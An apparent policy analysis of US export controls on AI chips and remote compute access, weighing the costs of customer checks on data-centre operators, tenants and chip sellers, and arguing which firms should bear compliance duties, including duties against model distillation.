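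Garcia Herrero thinks owners will lose more than banks. US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and were considering selling all four, so the rule may cost some American investors money by lowering the price they get.

### Chinese developers

Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that China rents 23 per cent of its computing power abroad in 2026. Two-thirds of that, or about 15 per cent of China's total, comes from Southeast Asia. Chinese developers won't lose all of it, because BIS may grant licences and smaller rentals don't need one.

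Chinese developers would find it hard to replace rented H100s with domestic chips. According to Garcia Herrero, two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100. On those figures, a developer would need about 1,700 to 3,000 of them to match 757 H100s, the most it can rent from one operator without a licence. Chinese AI chipmakers also have to compete with phone and car chip companies for capacity at SMIC, China's main foundry.

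The evidence of actual delay is weaker, because the reports about Zhipu's late GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's longer release cycle come from unnamed sources. One of them said the computing rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times. The rule was a week old when the article appeared, so it can't explain much of the delay up to then. Moonshot's forecast assumes that the company loses all its overseas computing, which is much more than the rule requires.

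Zhipu says its smaller GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that's right, the delay to GLM-5.5 may hurt Zhipu less than it appears to.

### American developers and their customers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what it spends on detecting distillation. Anthropic chose to bar Chinese-owned customers under its own policy, so the revenue it estimated it would lose is not a cost of any US regulation.

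There is little sign so far that businesses pay more for AI models because of these rules, and some might even pay less. If Chinese tenants leave a data centre in Johor and the operator cuts its prices to attract others, a developer that rents space there can run its models more cheaply and might eventually pass on some of the savings to a customer, such as an insurer in Oslo. The insurer is more likely to notice the identity checks and blocked requests that come with distillation safeguards than any change in price.

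### How a data centre passes on the cost of checks

The summary of the November rule gives no cost for the customer checks that the rule requires. BIS estimated in January that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes. That is about $50 if staff time costs $100 an hour, but the estimate covers little more than filling in the form.

Suppose an operator in Johor rents out 1,000 chips around the clock at $7 an hour each, which comes to 8.76 million chip-hours a year. If it spends $876,000 a year on customer checks, the checks cost 10 cents per chip-hour.

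If an operator has a new cost of 10 cents but its tenants can rent the same chips in Virginia for $7, it can't charge $7.10 and has to absorb the cost. If the tenant is a Malaysian bank that must keep its data in the country, and all the local operators have the same new cost, the price will probably rise to about $7.10 and the bank will pay.

The chip seller shares the cost of the operator's checks only if the operator can buy elsewhere. If AMD and Nvidia both want a $50 million order, the operator might get 3.5 per cent off. That would save it $1.75 million, or half the cost of its checks over four years. But with months-long waits for new chips, Nvidia has little reason to offer such a discount. Instead, it has helped some customers to borrow, which costs it nothing unless the project fails.

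For a small cost that falls on every operator in a competitive market, economists use this formula:

tenants' share = s / (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which operators reduce supply when the price they keep falls by 1 per cent, and d is the percentage by which tenants reduce their use when the price they pay rises by 1 per cent. In the first year s is low, because operators already own the chips and would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle. With s = 0.5 and d = 2, tenants pay 20 per cent of the cost, or 2 cents of the 10. A few years later operators can choose not to replace old chips, so s might be 6. With d still at 2, tenants then pay 75 per cent. Operators therefore tend to bear most of a new cost at first, and tenants bear more of it later.

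Checks also cost more per chip for small customers. Spread over a year, a $20,000 search through a chain of holding companies adds 29 cents per chip per hour for a tenant with eight chips, but only about 0.2 cents for one with 1,000. An operator may turn away small customers with complicated ownership, even if none of the owners is Chinese.

### Four tests for placing a duty

A government can keep these costs down by giving each duty to the company that can perform it best. Four questions help to identify that company:

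1. Who sees the relevant facts?
2. Who can stop the conduct?
3. Who can do so most cheaply?
4. Who has a reason to look away?

The third question comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The fourth question is needed because that party may also profit from the harm.

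### Chips

For physical shipments, the company that sells the finished server does well on the first three tests. It deals with the buyer, knows the delivery address and can refuse the order. A chip designer often deals only with the server maker, and a foundry may not know what the chip is for. The designer is better placed to build in location checks, because it can do the engineering once for millions of chips.

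A chip designer has a stronger financial incentive than a server maker to make a suspicious sale, because its profit margin is higher. Suppose each can make a suspicious $10 million sale and risks the maximum civil fine of twice that amount. A designer with Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent would earn $7.5 million, so the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught is above 37.5 per cent. A server maker with a 10 per cent margin would earn $1 million, so its threshold is 5 per cent. This calculation leaves out prison, lost export privileges and damage to reputation, which matter a lot to an established company. It still suggests that fines based on the value of a sale may be too low to deter the most profitable seller.

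During the current shortage, a seller that refuses one buyer can soon find another, so it is less tempted to be careless about whom it sells to. BIS should expect sellers to become less careful when supply catches up with demand.

The present arrangement, which makes each exporter and reseller responsible for its own transfers, therefore seems broadly right. Its weak point is that fines can't deter a reseller with no assets or reputation to lose. Larger companies further up the chain have to refuse to supply such resellers, and being more selective costs them little while chips are scarce.

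### Remote access

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Egan and Heim, made the case for relying on cloud companies well before BIS acted. It proposed customer checks modelled on those used by banks. Providers would verify customers whose computing use exceeded a very high threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government, which would adjust the threshold over time. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than stopping chip exports to whole countries, because a provider can withdraw access from one customer and keep serving the others.

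*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for compute providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against customers.

On the first three tests, the operator is the right party, because it chooses its customers and already has the billing records that show who uses which chips. A chip seller won't know who signs up with the operator a year after delivery.

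The operator does badly on the fourth. A tenant renting 1,000 B300s at $7.19 per chip per hour pays about $63 million a year, and losing that tenant could put the operator's loans in default. Somebody else therefore needs a reason to check the operator. Lenders are good candidates, since they can demand bank records and lose money if the operator loses its chip supply. But about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg in November that their firms hadn't changed their loan terms, so an operator that dislikes an American bank's questions may be able to borrow elsewhere. This is another reason for BIS to make audits of billing records a condition of each licence.

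The November rule adopts only part of what the researchers proposed. It requires operators to look for large Chinese-owned customers, but it doesn't create a general duty to report large training runs, and it doesn't cover data centres in the United States. The four tests don't justify leaving out US data centres, because an operator in Virginia sees the same facts as one in Johor and has the same reason to ignore them.

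#### Objections to relying on cloud companies

Customers have reason to worry about privacy. Heim and colleagues answer that a provider can learn a lot from chip counts, running times and network traffic without reading a customer's data or code. That helps, but those records can also be sensitive. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing to companies that compete with them in AI, and the records could show them when a competitor has started a large training run. A provider should therefore keep compliance records away from its own model developers. A European customer may also object to a US agency having its ownership details.

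Compliance costs also favour large companies, as the $20,000 search shows. A threshold spares operators whose customers are all small. Governments could reduce the cost further by letting an approved firm verify a customer's ownership once for all operators. Neither measure would offset the licence exclusion for US-headquartered buyers, which gives American cloud companies an advantage largely unrelated to how well they check their customers.

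The third objection is that customers will move to suppliers outside US control. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), written for the think tank CSIS, discusses the rule's implications for both industry and competition with China, which are closely connected here. A Chinese developer that leaves a Malaysian data centre for one with Huawei chips takes business from American suppliers and gives Huawei a customer to learn from. Garcia Herrero describes Chinese chips as weak and scarce, so few customers can leave yet, but the objection will become stronger as those chips improve. Non-Chinese customers have less reason to leave, but some may if licences take months or the rules keep changing.

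### Distillation

The argument for relying on cloud companies doesn't carry over to distillation, because training a student model can take very little computing. Take a student with 32 billion parameters and 800,000 examples, about what DeepSeek used for one of its R1 students, and assume 5,000 tokens per example. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

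6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (800,000 × 5,000) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

A cluster of 757 H100s running at 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed could process the examples once in about 43 minutes. A provider that looks for heavy use lasting months would miss this, and the rental would also stay below BIS's threshold.

The developer of the copied model is much better placed to comply. It sees the queries, can link accounts and hide the model's reasoning, and can build a safeguard once and use it for every customer. But it can't see everything when a cloud platform hosts the model or a software company sends thousands of users' prompts through one account. Those companies should have to watch for the patterns the developer describes and pass on warnings, but they don't need to run a full detection programme.

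A developer loses if a rival copies its model, so it has more reason to stop distillation than a data centre has to turn away a Chinese tenant. But distillers are paying customers, and the developer suffers only part of the harm if a copied model helps a foreign military. A legal duty to take reasonable precautions would reduce its incentive to keep serving them, as long as the duty applied only to the most capable models and didn't make the developer liable for every distiller it failed to stop.

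Developers also have a commercial reason to suspect distillation too readily, so the government should check their evidence and hear from the accused company before it lists or sanctions anyone.
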